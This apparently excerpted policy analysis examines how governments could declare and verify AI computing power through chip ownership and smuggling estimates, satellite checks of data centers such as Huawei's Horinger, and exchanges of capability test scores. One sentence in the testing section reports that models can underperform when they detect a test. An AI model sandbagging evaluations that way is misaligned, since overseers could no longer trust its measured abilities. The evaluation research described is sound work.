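Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts the world's AI computing power by owner. It reports that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, while Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent. Google alone had about 25 percent, or 5 million H100-equivalents. The figure for China covers chips sold to companies based there, not only chips that the government controls.

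Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, uses the same ownership data but measures the chips in gigawatts. China's share then rises to about 11 percent, because the chips that Chinese companies own draw more power per unit of rated speed. An H20, for example, can draw 400 watts, and its power per unit of speed is nearly four times that of an H100. If states declared the power of their chips instead of their speed, China would appear about twice as strong.

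The 15 percent figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose data are now part of Epoch AI's collection. It is based on where clusters are located and includes only those that researchers could find in public sources, so it partly reflects how much each country's companies publish. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures for verified Chinese clusters are lower bounds. The 15 percent figure also dates from early 2025, and China's share has been falling by Epoch AI's count of chip ownership.

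The newest estimate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, also counts by location, using customs records and domestic production. It reports that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

| What the figure counts | China's share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, by speed | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| The same chips, by power | About 11% | End of 2025 |
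| Known clusters inside China, by speed | 15% | Early 2025 |
| Imports and home production, by speed | About 10% | Since 2022 |

Counting chips by user would give different totals again. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI was using the most, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is probably more than all Chinese companies legally owned, but OpenAI owns very few chips and rents most of those it uses from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

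The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30 percent of the world total. Much of the rest does other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements for Facebook users. Other governments could not tell from a national total how much of the stock goes into building stronger AI, the use that worries them most.

These rules also don't show what a government controls. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the activities of companies based in a country from those that take place there. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities happens in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern. They conclude that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control.

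*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so by that measure this stock is more than half as large as everything Epoch's ownership count attributes to China. Hong Kong is part of China but a separate customs territory, and the chips were in storage. Depending on how the counting rule treats Hong Kong and stored chips, a truthful Chinese declaration could include all of them or none.

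Location is probably the best basis for a declaration, because inspectors can visit a place and the government there can let them in. Each state could also list the chips that its companies own or rent abroad. Other governments could compare that list with the host countries' declarations, much as the UN arms register lets them compare an exporter's report with an importer's.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

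The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so some of the chips there arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number in two ways. One starts from indictments and news investigations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by how much each sells. The combined central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected.

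In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) estimates that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This estimate is compatible with Epoch's figure because many of the smuggled chips are faster than an H100.

These chips change the picture considerably. Epoch's ownership data give China about 1.12 million H100-equivalents. Adding the central estimate for smuggling brings this to

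1.12 million + 0.66 million = 1.78 million,

or about 9 percent of the world total, with a range from 7 to 13 percent. (The world total stays the same, because the manufacturers' sales already include chips that smugglers later diverted.)

If China's government left the smuggled chips out, its declaration would miss more than a third of the stock. If it included them, it would show Washington how many chips get past its export controls, and perhaps which buyers to investigate. It may not have a good count itself, since selling these chips is legal inside China and many deals are small. But at least some of the trade is documented. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, among other sources, to trace likely routes through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

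Chips could also report their own location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method in which a chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere.

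Rented chips are a separate gap that the smuggling estimates do not cover. As of April 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in other countries. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) mentions a rule on remote access that the US Commerce Department issued in November. A company can start or end a rental without moving any hardware, so a declared figure for rented chips could change within days. But the owner can also cut off access, so a government worried about a crisis would have less reason to fear chips that its own companies rent out.

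Even the user's nationality doesn't show whose AI is running. American infrastructure also helps Chinese models spread, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.

China's own chips are harder for outsiders to count because the manufacturer and its records are inside the country. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia by early 2026 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Even a large error in estimating Huawei's output would therefore make little difference to the world total.

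### Checking the total against production

Inspectors at nuclear plants compare the material that went in with the material they can find, and investigate the difference. The same method, called a material balance, could work for chips:

unaccounted for = chips made − chips destroyed − chips traced.

Manufacturers' records could help other states check a declared stock of AI chips, because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make the memory. To hide a large stock of new chips, a state would have to keep them out of these companies' order records as well as out of satellites' view.

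Koopmanschap and Barten read Epoch's data as showing that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to a named company. These figures seem to be in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since they match Epoch's totals in that unit. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch listed 1.12 million under China as a whole and 3.36 million under other owners, some of them known smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

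At the 40 percent utilization used in earlier examples, the million missing H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, roughly thirty times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary companies and universities that no analyst has looked at, but the public figures alone cannot rule out a hidden project more than half the size of OpenAI's computing fleet at the end of 2025.

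The limit is also imprecise, because it is a small difference between large estimates. Epoch AI puts Google's stock of its own chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval, for one company's chips, is wider than the total amount supposed to be missing. Governments could calculate the limit much more precisely with manufacturers' records and serial numbers, which Epoch does not have.

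Other states could also check chip production against the supply of components. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks how many processor wafers, packages and memory stacks the industry uses. An H100 needs five memory stacks, so a manufacturer that concealed a million H100s would also have to account for five million stacks.

Other states can also test a declaration against trade records. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap shows investigators where to look, though it does not prove smuggling.

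A balance can also work for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia checked the company's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, and nobody has publicly proved where they went.

A material balance only works well if the records go back to the beginning. Scher and colleagues want states to locate existing chips as well as track new ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If production keeps growing as quickly as it has since 2024, a million missing chips will soon be a tiny fraction of the world's stock, but they will be just as capable as they are now.

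### How much would the number narrow the guess?

Even if all of this worked and other governments believed the declared total, they would still have to guess how efficiently the state uses its chips. As in the formula for effective compute, the chip total and the efficiency multiply, so on a logarithmic scale they add.

Take a rival whose stock outsiders know to within a factor of two, which is 0.3 on a base-10 scale. They know the efficiency of its methods to within a factor of about three, or 0.5. If the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty is

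√(0.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.58, or a factor of about 3.8.

Now the rival declares its chips, inspectors check them, and the uncertainty about the stock falls to 0.04, or about 10 percent. The total becomes

√(0.04² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.50, or a factor of about 3.2.

Suppose the best guess is that the rival has the equivalent of 2 million H100s used with ordinary methods. Before the declaration, the likely range is about 520,000 to 7.7 million. After inspectors have checked the declaration almost perfectly, the range is about 630,000 to 6.3 million, so the top is still ten times the bottom. Each range extends one standard deviation either way, so there is about a one in three chance that the truth lies outside it.

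These numbers are only illustrative, but they may overstate the value of a declaration. The 90 percent interval for smuggling puts China's stock at the end of 2025 between 1.41 and 2.72 million H100-equivalents, an uncertainty of only about 0.09 on the same scale. Other gaps, such as rented chips, would widen it. But if 0.09 were right, even a perfect inspection would hardly justify its expense, because it would reduce the total uncertainty only from a factor of 3.22 to 3.17.

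H100-equivalents also miss improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year by the usual 8-bit measure, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

Outsiders learn much more from the declaration when they already understand the rival's methods, perhaps because its developers publish them. If the uncertainty about efficiency is only 0.1, the same declaration cuts the total uncertainty from a factor of about 2.1 to about 1.3. China's leading developers have published a good deal about their methods, while American companies are more secretive, so Washington might learn more from a Chinese declaration than Beijing would from an American one.

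A count can also rule out very large efforts. If a state could prove that it had only 5,000 H100-equivalents, other states would know that it could do no more than an ordinary developer with 50,000, even if its methods were ten times as efficient as everyone else's. That is less than 3 percent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Other states could stop worrying that it was secretly building a rival to OpenAI, though it could still download someone else's model and adapt it. Most countries are in roughly this position, and for them the declaration would be easy to make and fairly convincing.

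A declared stock might matter most to China and the United States when it disagreed with the other's existing estimate. If Beijing declared 1.1 million H100-equivalents while American analysts estimated 1.8 million, Washington would have to decide whether China was lying, had used a different counting rule or did not know about chips smuggled into the country. That gap would be almost 40 percent of the American estimate. In the Vienna troop talks, NATO and the Warsaw Pact argued for years over a gap of about 16 percent of NATO's estimate.

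## Can data centers be declared and checked from outside?

A site with 100,000 AI chips needs large buildings, rows of cooling equipment and usually its own electrical substation. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can buy a satellite photograph of all this. Other states could therefore check a list of data centers more easily than a national total of chips, at least for the big sites.

An entry for a data center could look much like a brigade's entry in the Vienna Document. It would list the site's location, power capacity, cooling type, operator, and the number and type of chips. Satellites can confirm only some of these details.

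| Item | What a satellite can confirm |
|---|---|
| Location and buildings | Nearly everything, including the stage of construction |
| Power capacity | A rough figure, from cooling equipment and substations |
| Cooling | The type and number of units, if they are outdoors |
| Whether the site is running | Often, from water vapor, moving fans or heat |
| Operator | Nothing |
| Number and type of chips | Nothing directly |

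According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can identify most of a data center's outdoor equipment in satellite images if each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less. To count the small fans on some cooling units, the analyst needs pixels of less than 30 centimeters.

States would also have to agree on what counts as one site. Epoch AI groups buildings into one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and share an operator or hardware owner. Without such a rule, one government could list a campus as one site and another could list it as six.

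Appearances can mislead, too. Huawei's largest data center, in the Chinese province of Guizhou, is a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and an arched bridge, as The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes. It gives off a low, permanent hum. (Huawei isn't hiding the place, which has been in the newspapers.)

### How Epoch AI measures a site

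Epoch AI's researchers usually learn about a data center from company announcements, news reports, social media or permits, and then find it in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of Madison County, Mississippi, where a news report led them to look for Amazon data centers. They found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

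Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. The cooling is the most informative, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI has worked out from the specifications of hundreds of products how much heat a cooling unit of a given type and size can remove. It then calculates

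IT power = capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lights.

At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. They used the model to estimate the towers' total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

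Most checks have been less exact. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it, and Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also fails for Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

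Unless a company has said what it installed, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the building's power. It looks up which chips the owner had recently bought, assumes those went into the building, and divides the power by what each chip and its share of the server needs.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten, using older data, had put the figure at 15 percent. Neither figure is a detection rate, because the capacity missing from the database includes sites that Epoch AI has not tried to find. It chooses to study large sites, most of them in the United States and most opened since 2024. It also warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power.

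### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia is a good test of the method, because the owner discloses little and the site matters to the US government. Cottier and Bye (2026) summarize the study in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

The satellite images showed three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, one roof had only three cooling towers and some small chillers, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the north zone probably didn't hold powerful AI chips, and left it out. That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling. According to Huawei's documents, the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

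The researchers then looked for signs that the buildings were working. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts" around them, a sign that they were spinning, because a satellite records different colors a fraction of a second apart and a moving blade leaves a colored smear. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which follows the campus building by building, also mentions cars parked out front. It concludes that one building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August 2026. It estimates a December opening for the fourth, based partly on a Chinese local government's announcement that the building had passed a completion filing.

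Everything after that is inference:

- The cooling equipment implies room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment in the four buildings.
- Reports say that about 76 percent of the racks in the Horinger area are in use, which brings 286 megawatts down to about 217. The three working buildings account for 170 of those.
- Huawei's estimated chip sales, with four months allowed for installation, imply that these three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
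- A 910C has about 0.76 of an H100's rated speed, so the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a nearly fourfold range. That is wide for a site whose construction the researchers had traced back to the first land clearing in 2023, but it is narrow enough to answer some questions, such as how Horinger compares with the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate for Horinger, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of the interval.

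Suppose China declared 50,000 chips at Horinger. By Epoch AI's figures, each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 50,000 would need 75 megawatts. Other governments would ask what the remaining 95 megawatts were for. China could answer that many of the racks were empty, and photographs of the roof could not disprove it. The cooling equipment sets a rough upper limit on the number of chips inside, but someone would have to go in to count them.

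A declaration that listed only the largest data centers would also leave out most of China's chips. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main hubs and found only two other data centers likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Three sites of that size would hold about 240,000 H100-equivalents, or about 14 percent of the 1.78 million China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

### How small a site can outsiders find?

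Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. They take the number from Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are not much evidence. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

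A program that recognizes every data center it is shown can still mistake many factories for data centers when it searches a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are much use for finding even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic.

The physical explanation for the limit is more convincing than the sample, because the cooling equipment gets steadily more ordinary as a site shrinks:

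| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large chiller plants beside a fairly small building | Rarely: about 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners on a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

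Nothing visible from outside identifies a site with 100 H100-equivalents. Electricity records also become less useful for smaller sites. A power company can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but that load could come from a data center, a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts.

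The number of sites also grows quickly below the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. Governments could plausibly monitor the first group, but not the second.

A state that stayed just below 10 megawatts could run roughly 10,000 H100s. At the 40 percent utilization of the earlier examples, they would take about ten months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. Later stages of training can take far less. The 512 chips that DeepSeek used to greatly improve its model's mathematical ability would draw roughly half a megawatt, about as much as the smallest sites that Clymer's program missed.

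The limit is also measured in power, and each megawatt supports more computing as chips get more efficient. At Horinger, 10 megawatts supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028, or about 23,000 per 10 megawatts. So if states set the threshold for declaring a site in megawatts, they would have to keep lowering it to cover the same amount of computing.

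All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state could conceal a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. They think that hiding 100,000 would be difficult, but that outsiders could not completely rule it out. They add that it is very uncertain how much a state could hide if it tried. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining satellite images with inspections of suspicious sites and with supplier records, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. The accounts of chip production would also help, because a hidden site still has to get its chips from somewhere.

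### Who is using the chips, and for what?

Google's Omaha site is among the best documented in the world, with regulatory filings, clear images and a known owner, but Epoch AI still marks its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and the contracts for specific buildings are often secret.

Thermal images can add a little. Scher and Thiergart suggest that infrared could reveal data centers in use, because the buildings stay in a narrow temperature range all day. SatVu, which sells such images, says one of them showed which parts of a large American data center were active. But heat, like electricity use, does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers, let alone which model is running. Finding that out requires checking the workloads from inside, and the methods for doing that are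 still immature.

Baker and colleagues warn that developers are getting better at training a model across many smaller clusters, which makes a search for large buildings less useful. A declaration could partly allow for this by listing the fast connections between sites, just as the register proposed by Scher and colleagues lists those between chips within a cluster. Other states could then add up the linked sites and treat them as one. They would have trouble checking that the list was complete, though, because a buried cable looks the same whatever it carries.

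Computing power rented abroad is an even larger gap, because a list of sites and owners leaves out the tenants. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives about 670,000 H100-equivalents as a likely figure for what Chinese companies rent, if press reports are accurate, and cites a simulation by the newsletter ChinaTalk that gave about a million. Both estimates are weak, and the article's main point is that nobody knows the real figure. The lower one is still about eight times the central estimate for Horinger.

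ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot find out how China uses this computing power unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are, as banks do. A government with such a rule could add the main foreign tenants to its declaration. It would rely on the companies' records, and a customer can use an intermediary, but it would learn more about the users from those records than from satellites.

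### What operators already report

Companies already tell their own governments much of what a site declaration would contain. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and local governments often put the permit documents online. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and may include the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Backup capacity is often close to the peak demand of the whole site, though Epoch AI, which uses these documents heavily, finds this less reliable for the largest new sites.

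The name on an American data center permit may not reveal who will operate the site. Developers often buy land and file applications through obscure companies, partly to keep land prices from rising, according to Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building*. It mentions a six-building campus in Indiana that appears in environmental documents only as "Project Louie". A government that wanted to declare the operator would have to ask for more information than the permit office does.

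The European Union has something closer to a standard form. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report details each year such as their location, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use. That threshold is a twentieth of the 10-megawatt detection limit, so the rules cover many sites that satellites would probably miss. But they don't require sites to report how many AI chips they have or which models they run, and they exempt data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, which a rival would most want to know about.

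A state could start by sending others a selection of the documents its data center operators already file. This would cost little and would cover location, power and cooling fairly well. The exchange would be lopsided at first, because outsiders can already read many American permits but have far fewer documents for Chinese sites.

Outsiders have already compared companies' claims with images on a small scale. The Federation of American Scientists examined a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground. An image from the day before the announcement supports this. In April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete, but a photograph taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something different by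 the phrase, and a declaration between states would need to define its terms to avoid this ambiguity.

The other case is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the Federation, the permits available to xAI in 2024 covered 15 temporary gas turbines, and an aerial photograph in spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines that July, and an image from October showed 12. The check worked because the permits gave a number, the turbines stood outdoors, and a local authority had the power to act. A declaration of chips would also give a number, but the chips would be indoors and no local authority would have the power to act.

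A list of sites could also help an enemy choose targets, and Scher and colleagues point out that chips are easier to disable when a state gathers them in a few places. Rivals can already find the giant sites, so listing those adds little danger. Declaring their capacity and operators would probably reassure rivals more than it would endanger the sites. Small or military sites are harder. If states listed them at all, they would probably want to follow START, under which Washington and Moscow exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement.

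## Could states exchange the results of capability tests?

A capability test measures how many of a set of tasks an AI system completes. The result is much closer to what other governments want to know than a count of chips or a photograph of a cooling tower, and developers already publish many such results with each new model. A state could send the same figures to its rivals with almost no extra work. But the receiver would see only a percentage, and the sender would have chosen the model, the tasks and how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well.

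### What a score leaves out

A score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone who tries harder may get a higher score from the same weights, as the two setups for ARC-AGI-3 showed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack step by step. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that raising the number of tokens a model could use from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. The people running the model needed no extra skill for this. A state that honestly declared its score at 10 million tokens would therefore understate what a richer or more patient user could do.

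The number of attempts matters too. One range, called "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human professional roughly 20 hours, according to *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. If the true rate is 20 percent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a

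1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

chance of succeeding at least once. A declared score of 20 percent could therefore describe a model that nearly always gets in eventually. (A real company might notice the failed attempts. AISI points out that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.)

Failures are even weaker evidence. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 26 percent. A state would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1 percent.

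Another problem with published tests is that their questions and answers end up in the text that later models learn from. Developers also sometimes train for the test, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to teaching a high school student to the SAT. In 2024 researchers at the company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems in the style of a well-known public test. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, though the strongest models showed little difference. Leakage makes a score too high as a measure of general ability, while weak elicitation makes it too low, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which error is larger.

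The tests vary in quality. When Epoch AI reviewed eight of them in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

A state may also want to mislead. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when the Soviet Union had only a handful that were intercontinental. A government might exaggerate its AI to deter an enemy or impress allies. Or it might understate its AI so that a rival does not speed up its own program or tighten export controls.

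A state can understate its AI's abilities much more easily than it can exaggerate them. It can give its model less time and poorer tools, or submit last year's model, and the low score will be genuine. To get a falsely high score on tasks the model has never seen, the state would have to cheat more actively, for example by having people help. A test can therefore confirm a claimed ability fairly well, but it is poor at confirming that a state lacks a dangerous one, which is what a nervous rival would most like to know.

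Models can also underperform when they detect a test. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra (Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### Testing a rival's model without asking

A government can sometimes test a rival's model itself instead of relying on a declaration. China's developers publish the weights of most of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run them. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, used 19 tests to compare three DeepSeek models with American models.

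In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed "significantly below" the newest models with strong hacking abilities. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The Decoder reports that the American models reached the most severe level, full control of the target system, on 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

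TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it a foothold in the network. Both this result and the ExploitBench scores are true, but a government would probably quote the ExploitBench scores if it wanted to play down China's progress, and the result on The Last Ones if it wanted a bigger cyber budget.

Beijing could not have repeated the comparison. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the American models were unnamed. The institutes had also switched off the safeguards used in the public versions. This was a sensible way to measure the models' full ability, but an outsider with an ordinary account would get lower scores.

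A government that used the July assessment as its estimate of Chinese hacking ability would have been badly out of date within about three months. In late October, Moonshot announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new version matched one of Anthropic's strongest models from June on three new ranges with better security than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest range.

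ExploitBench became outdated just as quickly. In September, less than two months after the Kimi K3 assessment, OpenAI released a model with a perfect score on the benchmark, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*.

AISI also reports which older American model a Chinese model most resembles, a comparison that stays useful longer than a percentage. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 narrow hacking tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. In July, AISI put the overall lag of the best open models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the lag has stayed roughly the same since. Mantell and Stewart report an October estimate from Epoch AI of 6 to 7 months. The two organizations used different tests, so their rough agreement is encouraging.

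There are two large gaps in what foreign testers can learn this way. First, a developer may keep a stronger model than the one it publishes. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Foreign governments can download only the version that scored 81 percent, and they could not check even that score until the weights came out in November.

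The other gap is that a state can test another country's models this way only if their developers publish the weights. The strongest American models are closed, and according to Brookings, Washington restricted Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. American officials can therefore test most of China's models whenever they like, while Chinese officials cannot test the American models that worry them most. An exchange of test results would help Beijing more than Washington, which is one reason Washington might refuse.

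### What allied governments found

Friendly governments have already practiced testing models together. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not a founding member. (In December 2025 the members gave it a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.)

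The network has run three joint exercises:

- In November 2024 American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarizing or answering questions about a given text.
- In February 2025 Singapore led tests of whether two open models refused harmful requests in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. The teams used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts.
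- In July 2025 nine members, without the United States, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks.

All the teams in the first exercise had the same weights and no reason to deceive each other. The network still concluded that small differences in method could affect the results. In the second, the members had to compare the AI programs' grades with those of human graders, because the two did not always agree. The third concentrated on how to run such tests and treated the scores as secondary.

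AISI's figures show roughly how much results can vary even within one institute. In its April 2026 evaluation, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks. Digital Watch reports that when AISI tested GPT-5.5 a few weeks later, its figure for Mythos Preview was 68.6 percent. The set of tasks had probably changed. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent, so whether it did slightly better or slightly worse than Mythos Preview depends on which figure is used.

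### One index, two different models

A government that receives hundreds of test results will be tempted to combine them into one number. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this as carefully as anyone, and in November 2026 it ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly level at the top. Epoch AI then tried both on work that its own employees do. Astra met an average of 65 percent of the standard for employees, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

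The tasks include designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Epoch AI's staff grade each piece of work by hand, against the same requirements they would use for a colleague's work. A score of 100 percent means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. None of the six models in the November study scored that high on any task.

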